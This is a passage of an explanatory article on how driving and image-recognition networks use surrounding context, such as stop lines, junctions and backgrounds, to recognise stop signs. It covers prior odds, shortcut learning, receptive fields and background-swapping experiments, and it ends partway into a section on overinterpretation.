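# How driving networks use context to recognise stop signs and other traffic signs

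## Stop signs, driving networks and what counts as context

A stop sign is a red octagon that marks where drivers must halt before entering a junction. Self-driving cars and cars that assist a human driver must find these signs in camera images, usually with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from many examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Training rewards a correct answer regardless of which features of the image the network used to reach it. A network can therefore learn to recognise a stop sign by its colour and shape, by the white line across the road in front of it, or by a mixture of the two. Accuracy alone rarely shows which features the network uses, and the difference matters most on roads where the sign and the line do not appear together.

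### Four kinds of system

Researchers study the use of context in systems whose inputs and outputs differ considerably. The simplest is a classifier that receives only a small crop of a photograph containing the sign and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "yield". Its only context is the bit of sky, foliage or pole left around the sign. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how large datasets later moved sign recognition from such crops towards real scenes, with small signs and cluttered backgrounds.

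A detector takes the whole camera frame of those scenes and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Distance is a large part of the difficulty. At 200 metres, a traffic sign may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, according to a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). Lettering is unreadable at that size, but the road around the sign still fills the frame.

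An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data into a planned path or speed. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a system as end-to-end if developers train the whole mapping towards a driving action, a trajectory or a motion plan. The inputs can include camera images, radar, laser scans (lidar), the car's own state and a route. The outputs can be steering and throttle, or a row of points for the car to follow. Some of the context may not come from cameras. For example, the model in *AutoE2E* (2026) receives a picture of a detailed map and another of the chosen route at every step. An end-to-end model does not have to output the words "stop sign". It can slow down in the right place without any identifiable sign-recognition step, which makes its cues much harder to trace. This difficulty arises with the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot.

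Some driving models also handle language. The one in *ExploreVLA* (2026) takes recent front-camera images, a command in words and the car's status, and produces future waypoints together with predicted camera images and depth maps. Some of the models that *Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews write out the controls or the path as text, and others pair a language network with a separate planner. An engineer can question such a model directly. For example, *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for any visible traffic signs, their meaning, and whether they affect the car's current movement. However, a good answer does not prove that the model used the same evidence to plan the path.

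A model that uses language does not necessarily use a sign's surroundings. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the model receives a cropped sign and an instruction to answer only from the text and symbols on it, so its use of context is closer to a classifier's than to a driving model's. Because a system can use only the information in its input, results on cropped signs are weak evidence about a car, which can also use the junction, the traffic and perhaps a map.

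### What is on the sign and what is around it

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the national standard for American road signs, and its *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for stop signs. The Maryland State Highway Administration's drawing of the sign specifies white lettering on a red background, both retroreflective, meaning that they send light back towards its source. The sign cues are the outline, the red, the word STOP and the bright reflection. Lazar and colleagues use the reflection because the coating gives a strong lidar return even when darkness or glare prevents the camera from seeing the sign. From behind, the red and the lettering are out of view, but the outline usually remains because FHWA advises against mounting another sign on the back if it would stick out past the octagon's edge.

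Context cues for a stop sign lie outside the octagon. The nearest is the pole. Others include the stop line, any lettering on the road surface, the crossing road and any traffic on it, an earlier "stop ahead" sign, and a car braking in front. An onboard map may already contain the sign's position.

Much of this regularity comes from FHWA's manual. FHWA requires a stop sign to be on the near side of the intersection, to the right of the approach it governs, and advises placing it within 50 feet of the edge of the road being crossed. If something restricts the view of a sign in that position, engineers must put up a Stop Ahead sign before it. Where only one road has to stop, the signs normally go on the minor road. A plain crosswalk, marked by two parallel lines across the road, is also a clue, because FHWA recommends it only where the approach has traffic lights, a STOP sign or a YIELD sign.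 Traffic lights make a stop sign less likely, since the manual forbids stop signs at signal-controlled approaches except in three listed situations.

A network that uses the surroundings to recognise a stop sign is therefore relying on a real correlation, at least in the United States. Some cues are less reliable than others. Stop lines also appear at traffic lights, and the car in front may be braking for a pedestrian or a parking space. Plaques under the octagon, such as ALL WAY and EXCEPT RIGHT TURN, are harder to classify. They are separate panels, so strictly they count as context, but EXCEPT RIGHT TURN changes whether a driver turning right has to stop.

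### Tesla's stop signs in 2020

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, used stop signs in his 2020 talks to show how much more varied real signs are than a plain red octagon on a pole. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2020) sorted the examples from his talk at CVPR, a large research conference, into four groups. In the first, objects hide part of the sign. In the second, the sign is mounted on something other than a post. The third has signs that exempt some drivers from stopping, as FHWA's EXCEPT RIGHT TURN plaque does. The fourth has signs that apply only at certain times, such as those on a school bus, on a swinging gate or in a road worker's hand.

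Better detection would fix only some of the problems on that list. It would help when leaves block a sign, but when a sign has an exception plaque or is folded away on a bus, the network may detect the octagon easily and the car may still do the wrong thing.

The news item *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla handled signs partly hidden by leaves, based on a talk Karpathy gave in February of that year. Engineers noticed that the boxes their software drew around these signs flickered, a symptom of an unsteady detector. They used their existing images of hidden signs to train a model to spot similar cases, then sent it to customers' cars with instructions to send back matching images. The fleet returned tens of thousands of new examples, and the engineers trained on those to improve accuracy before adding the result to the main driving software. The search model did not have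 to be very accurate as long as it found enough candidates over a very large number of miles, because people could check them afterwards. Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020) reported that Karpathy described a few dozen people working on the networks and a "huge" team labelling images.

This collection method probably had the side effect of making the networks rely more on a sign's surroundings. A photograph of a stop sign behind a branch shows little red and perhaps two letters, but it still shows the whole junction. A network that learns to label thousands of such photographs correctly has few cues from the sign itself, so it is likely to give more weight to the pole, the line and the crossing road. This is an inference from the method, not a measurement of Tesla's networks. The episode is also too old to be a good guide to how Tesla's cars handle stop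 signs now. In early 2020, the company's software combined the outputs of 48 separate networks.

### Is it there, does it apply, should the car stop?

Three questions help sort out Karpathy's examples: is a stop sign present, does it apply to this car, and should the car stop?

Whether a stop sign is present, whether it applies to the driver and whether the driver should stop now are separate questions, and their answers often differ. A driver on a main road may see a stop sign that applies only to traffic from a side street. A driver who has stopped at a sign and found the way clear should now drive on, even though the sign is still present and applies. A driver with no sign in view should still stop for a child in the road. A report that a car "failed to recognise a stop sign" could therefore describe an error on any of the three questions, and each error would need a different remedy.

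A system can often tell that a sign is present from the sign alone, if it is close and unobstructed, but needs other information to tell whether the sign applies to the car. Suppose a small access road with a stop sign runs beside a highway, and a car on each road photographs the sign from a similar distance. Cropping both photographs to the octagon can produce practically identical images, even though the sign applies only to the car on the access road. A system that receives only the crop has to give the same answer for both cars, so it gets one of them wrong. More training cannot help, because the crop does not show which road the car is on.

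The crop gives some evidence of which traffic a sign is for, since a sign facing another direction looks squashed and a sign seen from behind shows no lettering. But the sign on the access road also faces the highway traffic, so its angle doesn't show which road it applies to.

Lazar and colleagues built a filter to decide which signs apply to the car. It compares each sign's position with the drivable area, which it takes from the lane geometry in a map, and discards signs that belong to other roads. It also discards signs that show their backs and signs more than 100 metres away, a distance that a car covers in about 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second. A final classifier assesses whether the sign's instruction fits the path the car is on. Only the check for the back of a sign could run on a crop, since the other steps need information from outside it. The distance limit arguably tests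 whether the car needs to respond yet rather than whether the sign applies, because a sign 120 metres ahead in the car's own lane already applies.

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a task in which a model must match a given sign to its lane. California's transport department, Caltrans, advises road agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to consider tying each sign clearly to its lane or road, for example where roads run parallel (*Provisions for Traffic Control Devices*, 2026). A map can also show which signs or lights apply. In 2020, Electrek quoted Karpathy as saying that companies such as Waymo knew from their maps which traffic lights were relevant, while Tesla's cars had to work out every intersection as if they were seeing it for the first time. Zhao and colleagues still list linking signs to lanes, road segments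 and rules as future work.

### When the sign and its surroundings disagree

A network can tell whether a stop sign is present without using context, so networks can differ in how much they rely on it. At the two extremes are an imaginary network that uses only sign cues and one that uses only context cues.

| Scene | Example | Output from sign cues alone | Output from context cues alone |
|---|---|---|---|
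| Sign in its usual surroundings | An octagon on a pole beside a stop line | Stop sign | Stop sign |
| Sign in unusual surroundings | An octagon in a road worker's hand, far from any junction | Stop sign | No sign (a miss) |
| Usual surroundings without a sign | A stop line and a crossing road, no octagon | No sign | Stop sign (a false alarm) |
| Neither | Open highway | No sign | No sign |

Real networks fall somewhere between the two. Both imaginary networks are right about a sign in its usual surroundings and about the open highway, so a test made up of such scenes cannot distinguish them, however large it is. Ordinary driving produces many of these scenes but few that would distinguish the networks, so researchers mostly have to find or create those.

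The table scores only whether a sign is correctly reported as present or absent. When the usual surroundings appear without a sign, "stop sign" is a false report, but slowing down may still be excellent driving, because a lorry may have knocked the sign over or a hedge may have grown across it. In a single image, a sign completely hidden by a hedge looks the same as no sign.

Context becomes a source of error when conditions change. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so in other conditions. Suppose a company gathers all its images in a city that paints a stop line at every stop sign and nowhere else. The line predicts the sign perfectly there, so a network may learn to depend on it. On country roads without painted lines, the network can then miss signs in plain view. The line is good evidence in the city and becomes a shortcut only when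 the car drives where signs and lines don't reliably appear together.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a network was trained in and those it is used in. Lazar and colleagues measured its effect by training a detector on images from 14 European countries. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the signs and drawing the boxes tightly. The detector scored 0.55 on European test images and 0.38 on Qualcomm's own collection from more than 60 countries, although the sensors were the same in both. After further training on Qualcomm's images, it reached 0.65 on that collection, so the earlier score was not lower simply because the images were harder. Both the signs and the roads around them vary between countries, so the comparison doesn't show which cues caused the drop.

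## Why training teaches a network to use the surroundings

Stop signs are common where a side road meets a main road and rare along an open highway. A network that uses this difference predicts labels more accurately, so training teaches the network to use it. How much the surroundings should count depends on how clearly the sign appears in the camera image.

### Prior odds and the evidence in the pixels

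The odds of a stop sign are the probability that one is there divided by the probability that none is. A probability of 3 in 10 means odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simple when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a stop sign come from the surroundings alone, without the pixels at the spot where the sign would be. The likelihood ratio is the probability of those pixels if a stop sign is there, divided by their probability if there isn't one. A ratio of 1 means the pixels don't help tell whether a stop sign is there.

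In this example with invented figures, a camera records a red fragment among leaves. The fragment has a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning it is 20 times as likely to appear if a stop sign is there as if there isn't one. On an open highway, where 1 in 1,000 such spots has a stop sign, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. At the exit of a side road, where 3 in 10 such spots have a sign, the same multiplication turns odds of 3 to 7 into 60 to 7, a probability of about 90%. A clear view of the whole octagon might have a ratio of 100,000, enough to reach 99% even on the highway.

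| View of the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability on the open highway | Probability at the side-road exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fragment behind leaves | 20 | 2% | 90% |
| Clear octagon | 100,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Context therefore matters most when the view of the sign is poor. The surroundings completely change the answer for the fragment but barely affect it for the clear octagon. Poor views are routine because a car usually gets a poor, distant view of a sign before it gets a clear one.

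Context seems to help people under similar conditions. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people recognised objects in low-resolution images about as accurately from context alone as from the objects' appearance alone.

The example simplifies by using the same likelihood ratio in both places. Red awnings and brake lights are common in a shopping street, so a red fragment is weaker evidence of a stop sign there than on a country lane. A real network has to learn how the surroundings change both the prior and the strength of the evidence from the pixels.

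### How a network learns the sum

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior is −6.9 on the highway and −0.8 at the side-road exit. The red fragment adds 3.0 and the clear octagon adds 11.5. For the fragment at the side road, the total is about 2.1, which converts back to a probability of 90%.

Neural networks can easily represent such a sum. The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and a fixed curve converts the total into a probability. With two possible labels, that total is a log-odds. In the example, a feature that responds to side-road exits would need a weight of about 6, the gap between the two priors, and one that responds to red fragments would need about 3.

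The network learns these weights during training, so no engineer has to set them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain that a network trained with a common error measure estimates the probability of each class given the input, if training reaches the minimum of that error. One such measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label.

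Using context can greatly reduce a network's loss. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of red fragments from highways and from side-road exits, with the invented frequencies above. A network that ignores context can do no better than give every fragment the average probability, 46%, and its average loss is 0.69. A network that gives 2% on highways and 90% at side roads has an average loss of 0.22. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so the network tends to develop a weight for the side road.

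### When the frequencies change

The context term is correct only for the frequencies in the training data. Suppose the car moves to a region where 3 in 100 side-road exits have a stop sign instead of 3 in 10. The prior should now be −3.5, but the network still adds −0.8, so it gives the red fragment a 90% probability of being a stop sign when the correct figure is 38%. If the car instead moves to a region where stop signs are more common, the network's probabilities are too low, and it misses signs that it would have caught with a better prior. For a clear octagon, the correct probability stays above 99.9% in both the 3-in-10 and 3-in-100 regions, so the wrong prior again does harm when the view is poor.

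If engineers know the new frequencies, they can correct the output without retraining. Saerens and colleagues multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to 1. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) gives the same correction in logarithms, as a term added to each class's score. The correction is exact only if the network's probabilities were accurate for the training data.

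Saerens and colleagues tested this correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a network on equal numbers of examples from each class, then tested it on data in which one class made up only 10% of the cases. Accuracy was 90.1% without the correction, 94.0% when they corrected the outputs using the true class frequencies, and 93.6% when they used estimated frequencies. An algorithm estimated these from the unlabelled test data by repeatedly averaging the network's corrected outputs.

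Roads pose a harder problem, because this method corrects one overall frequency per class. The total number of stop signs can stay the same while the kind of junction they stand at changes. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) model that situation in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They keep the frequency of each label fixed, along with the way an image looks for a given label and background, and change only how labels are paired with backgrounds. In their numerical example, the best possible predictor for the training data does worse after the change than a guess made without looking at the input. They also point out that the problem cannot be detected from a single dataset, because the pairing is constant within it.

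### Causes and their companions

A photograph is correctly labelled "stop sign" because of the octagon, not the stop line that accompanies it on the road. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) formalises this distinction by using a mask to split each image into a foreground, which determines the label, and a background, which determines some other attribute.

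The training loss contains no such mask and depends only on the network's output and the correct label. If a stop line appears in exactly those training images that contain an octagon, a network can use either cue to produce the same outputs, and therefore the same loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, where the car's body is the causal cue and a highway behind it is a spurious one. Nothing in ordinary training prevents the classifier from using only the highway.

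Collecting more images of the same kind does not help. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which is about language models, finds that the standard training loss gives identical gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, for learning what usually occurs together and for learning what would happen if someone intervened. Separating the two takes evidence from interventions. For road signs, one intervention is a counterfactual edit, which changes a single element of an image, such as erasing the stop line but leaving the octagon. In models that copy human drivers, the same weakness can lead to causal confusion, in which a model acts on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of on its cause.

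A network may learn to rely on the surroundings even when it sees the octagon so clearly that context adds almost nothing. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar effect in a simple linear model. Each example in the experiment was a list of 300 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. One number always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and had the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random noise. The model got all 1,000 training examples right. On test data where the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than chance, although using only the number that always equalled the label would have given 100%.

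The sizes of the numbers explain this. When a linear model can separate its training examples perfectly, training with cross-entropy moves it towards the smallest weights that separate them all by a fixed margin. A small weight on the large number is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. The model gets the rest right by memorising their random noise, and this combination needs smaller weights than relying on the perfect number.

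Puli and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks, but their proof for the linear case assumes that the shortcut is large and exceptions are few. Road scenes plausibly meet both conditions, since a junction covers many more pixels than a distant stop sign and most signs stand in their usual places. The experiment does not show how strong the effect would be in a driving network. Still, it makes the odds calculation less reassuring, because that calculation describes an ideal predictor and not necessarily the one that training produces.

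A network can also learn a shortcut before it learns to rely on the intended feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a test with coloured handwritten digits in which a network learned the colour, the shortcut, early in training, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour. That fits the odds calculation if the noise obscured the shapes more than the colours.

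### How the surroundings reach the sign's features

A network can use context only if information from the rest of the image reaches the features that describe the sign. In a convolutional network, each layer computes every output value from a small window of the layer below, often three values by three. Stacking layers widens the receptive field, the region of the original image that can affect one value.

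*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a given output. The field's width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A layer's stride is the number of positions its window moves between one output and the next. With five layers, each with a window three positions wide and a stride of 2, the field grows to 3, 7, 15, 31 and then 63 pixels wide.

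| Layer | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 63 |

With a stride of 1, the same five layers would reach only 11 pixels. With the larger stride, a sign 10 pixels wide fits inside the field by the third layer. By the fifth, the sign fills less than 3% of the field, and the rest is its surroundings. Real networks have much wider fields. Araujo and colleagues calculate a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 3,039 for the deeper Inception-ResNet-v2. In the newest networks they examined, the field usually covered the whole image.

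However, the pixels in a receptive field do not all have equal influence. Along one dimension of the five-layer network with a stride of 1, 243 routes lead from the 11 input pixels to a single output. The centre pixel has 51 of these routes, and the pixel at each edge has one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field's width grows in direct proportion to the number of layers. Adding layers therefore widens the effective receptive field, the area with significant influence on the output, but that area takes up a smaller share of the full field.

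Luo and colleagues also measured a network that labels every part of a street scene. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. This suggests that evidence from further away helped to reduce the loss, although they did not test why the field grew.

An effective field of 150 pixels is 15 times as wide as a 10-pixel octagon, so it still leaves plenty of room for context around a distant sign. When the car gets close enough for the octagon to be 100 pixels wide, the same field extends only a little past its edges. In a network like this one, the surroundings would make up less of the input as the sign became easier to read, roughly as they should according to the odds calculation. However, Luo and colleagues measured how the output responds to very small changes in each pixel, which may not show how it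 would respond to a large change such as erasing a whole stop line.

Many detectors process the full camera frame with convolutions and then cut out the features under each candidate box. By then, those features already contain information from outside the box. Some designers deliberately add more context. The driving detector in *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relates candidate boxes to one another and summarises the whole scene from the most confident boxes and their positions. It combines these relations and the summary with each box's own features before choosing a label.

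Attention lets a network use distant parts of an image more directly. The network typically divides the image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. For each patch, it computes how relevant every other patch is and mixes in their contents in proportion to that relevance. A patch showing part of an octagon can take in information from a stop line on the far side of the frame in one step, where a convolutional network would need many layers. *Stranger Things* (2026) lists several families of detectors built this way, including DETR and its successors. These networks learn in training how to score relevance, so a patch that helps to predict the label can gain influence whether it shows a cause of the label or something that tends to appear alongside it.

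Cropping the image before it enters the network blocks both routes. In the invented example, the classifier then has only the 46% average to use for every red fragment. The choice of crop can still provide some context, because a spot that a detector or a person has already picked out as a likely sign has a much higher prior probability of being one than a random patch of the frame. Cropping the features after the full frame has gone through the network removes much less context.

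### Useful evidence and bias

Most object detectors of the 2000s examined one small window of an image at a time, so researchers had to add context as a separate step. For example, Antonio Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003) used statistics of the whole image to predict which objects it was likely to contain and their likely positions and sizes.

In *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* (2009), Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues tested how much context improves detection. They took a leading window-based detector and rescored its candidate boxes according to whether the scene suited the object and whether the object's position and size were plausible. On PASCAL VOC 2008, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object, this raised average precision from 18.2 to 19.4 out of 100. A further step, which traced each object's outline and reclassified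 it, raised the score to 22.0. That step relies largely on the object's own appearance, so only part of the total improvement comes from the surroundings.

The gains were larger for small and partly hidden objects, which matches the odds calculation. On a separate set of images, average precision rose from 6.7 to 12.0 for small objects, but only from 9.3 to 9.7 for large ones. It rose from 4.8 to 7.5 for partly hidden objects and from 10.4 to 11.5 for the others. Of the three kinds of scene evidence, size contributed most. Size could also help with stop signs, since their real dimensions vary little and a red patch of the wrong height for its distance is probably something else.

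Divvala and colleagues also found that scene context lowered the scores for bicycles, buses and cows. Most of the largest drops in confidence were for objects outside their usual settings. Many of the remaining mistakes confused classes that share a setting, such as cats and dogs. Similarly, stop and yield signs both stand at junctions, so a junction makes either sign more likely but does little to distinguish them.

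Later work pays more attention to those drawbacks, because current networks take in context whether or not anyone adds it. *ContextShift* (2026) says context improves detection, but also cites evidence that changing only the background can make a detector miss an object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and grouped its answers by background. For images with a railway track, the most common answers were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. The paper attributes this to the many training images that show trains on tracks. Background measurably affects many classifiers, and *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing the natural background cut accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

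A weight of 6 for a side-road exit helps the network wherever signs are as common at such exits as in the training data, but causes false alarms where they are much rarer. Setting that weight to zero would prevent those false alarms, but the network would again assign every red fragment a 46% chance of being a stop sign, even at side-road exits where a stop sign is very likely.

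## What image classifiers read from backgrounds and faint patterns

Researchers can test how much a classifier relies on the background by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. If the classifier's label changes, the new background is the likely cause. Most of these experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to traffic lights. The classifier has to give each photograph one label.

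### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They removed the objects and trained networks on what remained. These networks classified 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may have come from the size of the blanked-out box, since a network trained only on cut-out objects scored 23% on pictures with no object.

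They then pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one from another image of the same class and one from an image of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from the cutting, so any difference in accuracy comes from what the background shows. With random backgrounds, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 for networks trained on only the nine classes. Adding more training images of the same kind barely narrowed the gap, but training on randomly mixed backgrounds almost closed it. For about 35% of the test images, a network trained on ordinary photographs classified the original correctly but misclassified the object on a random background.

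Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. This search amounts to a deliberate attack, so the losses of 6 to 22 points are a better guide to ordinary mismatches.

More accurate networks classified images better from the background alone, but their accuracy also fell less when the background was misleading. If a network recognises the object better, the object adds more to the log-odds of the correct class, which can outweigh a misleading background. A network can therefore become more robust without ignoring context.

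### Grading the mismatch

In that test, a background either suits the object's class or doesn't. *How Far Is Too Far?* introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a test set in which the mismatch varies by degree. The researchers used ImageNet photographs with precise object outlines from an existing dataset. They removed the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the gap with an image-editing program and checked each result by eye. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four objects from each class at random positions onto each of 260 backgrounds, producing 953,862 pictures. On average, the objects took up a little under half of the picture's width and height.

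The measure of mismatch comes from classifiers' own weights. The last layer of a classifier holds one row of weights for each class, and an image scores highly for a class when its features line up with that row. Classes that look alike to the network tend to have similar rows. The researchers defined the distance between two classes as

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their rows

The distance between two classes is 0 if their rows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers calculated it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. For each background, they then ranked all classes by their distance from the class of the original object. If that object was a hen, other birds come early in the ranking.

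The researchers first tested objects and backgrounds separately, before combining them. Removing the natural background caused the loss of 12 to 16 points mentioned earlier, and the loss was nearly the same whether black, white or random noise replaced it. When the researchers removed the object instead, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, roughly nine times the share expected by chance.

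In the combined pictures, accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower at the 25 most distant ranks than at the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

Part of that loss has little to do with mismatch, because some cut-outs are harder to recognise on any background and these were not spread evenly along the scale. After the researchers adjusted for this, for differences between backgrounds and for each object's size and position, the average loss shrank to 9.9 points. In a separate sample, visible seams around the pasted objects explained almost none of the loss.

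Eight of the tested models also supplied weights for the distance scale, so the result could be partly circular. However, models from unrelated families lost 13.3 points on average, nearly as much as the 15.4 points lost by those eight. The choice of distance measure matters more. When the researchers ranked the classes by the meaning of their names, by their positions in a dictionary's tree of concepts or by how similar their photographs look, accuracy first fell and then rose again. The steady decline therefore depends on how classifiers tell classes apart, and a background that seems absurd to a person does not necessarily mislead a network.

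The trend reversed for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, where accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. The correlation was strong for 25 of these. The most harmful backgrounds were mainly nature scenes, while weak or reversed effects were more common in human settings, such as rooms, yards and roads. The researchers suggest that a natural scene may create narrower expectations about its contents than a human setting, but they did not test this. Only ten of the 260 backgrounds were roads, too few to say much about streets.

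Even an object's original background can make it harder to recognise. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, recognised 62% of objects in full scenes and 71% with the background masked. The background helped InternVL, another such model.

### Inside a vision transformer

*How Far Is Too Far?* examines how these errors arise in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 75,000 of the combined pictures. The network applies attention to 196 patches of each picture and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. It also keeps an extra list, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch. The token gathers information from the patches over 12 blocks of processing, and the last layer computes the network's answer from it.

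The same last layer can also read a patch. Applying it to a patch's numbers gives the class which that patch alone would support, a technique known as the logit lens. The researchers compared this class with the object's class and with the class the background came from:

pull = distance to the background's class − distance to the object's class

If the class a patch supports is 0.7 away from the background's class and 0.2 away from the object's, the patch's pull is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, which favours the object. A negative pull favours the background, and patches with a pull near zero count as undecided. The researchers then sorted the pictures into four outcomes.

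| Outcome | Network's answer | Evidence in the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Right | At least 20 patches give the object's exact class, and over 75% of decided patches favour the object |
| Contested win | Right | Weaker or mixed |
| Found but lost | Wrong | At least 20 patches give the object's exact class |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 patches give the object's exact class |

The network got 57% of the pictures right. In another 14% it detected the object but lost it, and in the remaining 29% it never detected the object.

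When the network classifies a picture correctly, the number of patches that give the object's class grows from about 2 in the early blocks to 142 at the end. The objects covered only about a tenth of the picture, or 20 patches, so most of those 142 patches show background and have picked up the object's class from other patches. When some patches give the right class but the network's final answer is wrong, the number stops growing at about 54.

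Until the second-to-last block, the CLS token and the patches in these pictures both move towards the object's class. In the last block, the patches keep moving towards it but the token moves away, and the token's closeness to the class drops from about 0.48 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The right class is still among the token's top five in 98.7% of found-but-lost pictures, typically in second place.

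These cases suggest that the network sometimes fails to combine evidence it has already extracted. However, their share changed only modestly with distance, and most of the additional errors at large distances were pictures in which the network never detected the object. The CLS token may not be the only weak point, because a similar transformer that averages its patches instead of using a token lost 14.9% of the objects by failing to combine evidence.

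The researchers also tried to recover the lost objects with a simple rule. It replaces the network's first choice with the runner-up if the two scores are close, the two classes are far apart on the distance scale, and the patches supporting the runner-up in the second-to-last block are more tightly clustered than those supporting the first choice. The rule considers clustering because an object sits in one place, whereas evidence from the background tends to be scattered.

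The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost pictures and 428 other errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points. A looser version gained 6.5 points but made more than three times as many correct answers wrong. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 pictures, so the gain probably overstates the rule's benefit. With the same thresholds, the rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers. All the pictures had foreign backgrounds, but in ordinary photographs the background usually supports the right answer, so a rule that discounts it could lower accuracy.

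### When a new object disturbs a detector

Detectors, which have to find every object in a scene, are closer than classifiers to what a car uses. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant in many positions and in one labelled it a chair. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

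The living room example makes the problem look more common than it was. Across 29 pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues scored how well the detector's boxes for the original objects matched before and after a new object was pasted in, with 1 as a perfect match. The score fell below 0.5 for 20.6% of the positions. When they counted only positions where the new object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the serious disturbance thus came from the new object covering others, and a smaller part from its effect on objects it did not cover.

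They traced that influence in one picture, where a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label became "cat". Replacing the black outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". The cat's label therefore depended on pixels that weren't part of the cat, both inside and outside the box.

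Causes other than mixed features may also have contributed. The pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, and detectors delete boxes that overlap too much, so losing one box can let another survive and set off further changes. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos emphasised the mixing, explaining that by the top of a network, any feature in any location can interfere with any output. In a small test of Google's image-reading service, moving a keyboard also changed the reading of text on a distant sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

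### Confident answers from a few pixels

People can see that a background is misleading, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for cues that people would not recognise as evidence at all. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

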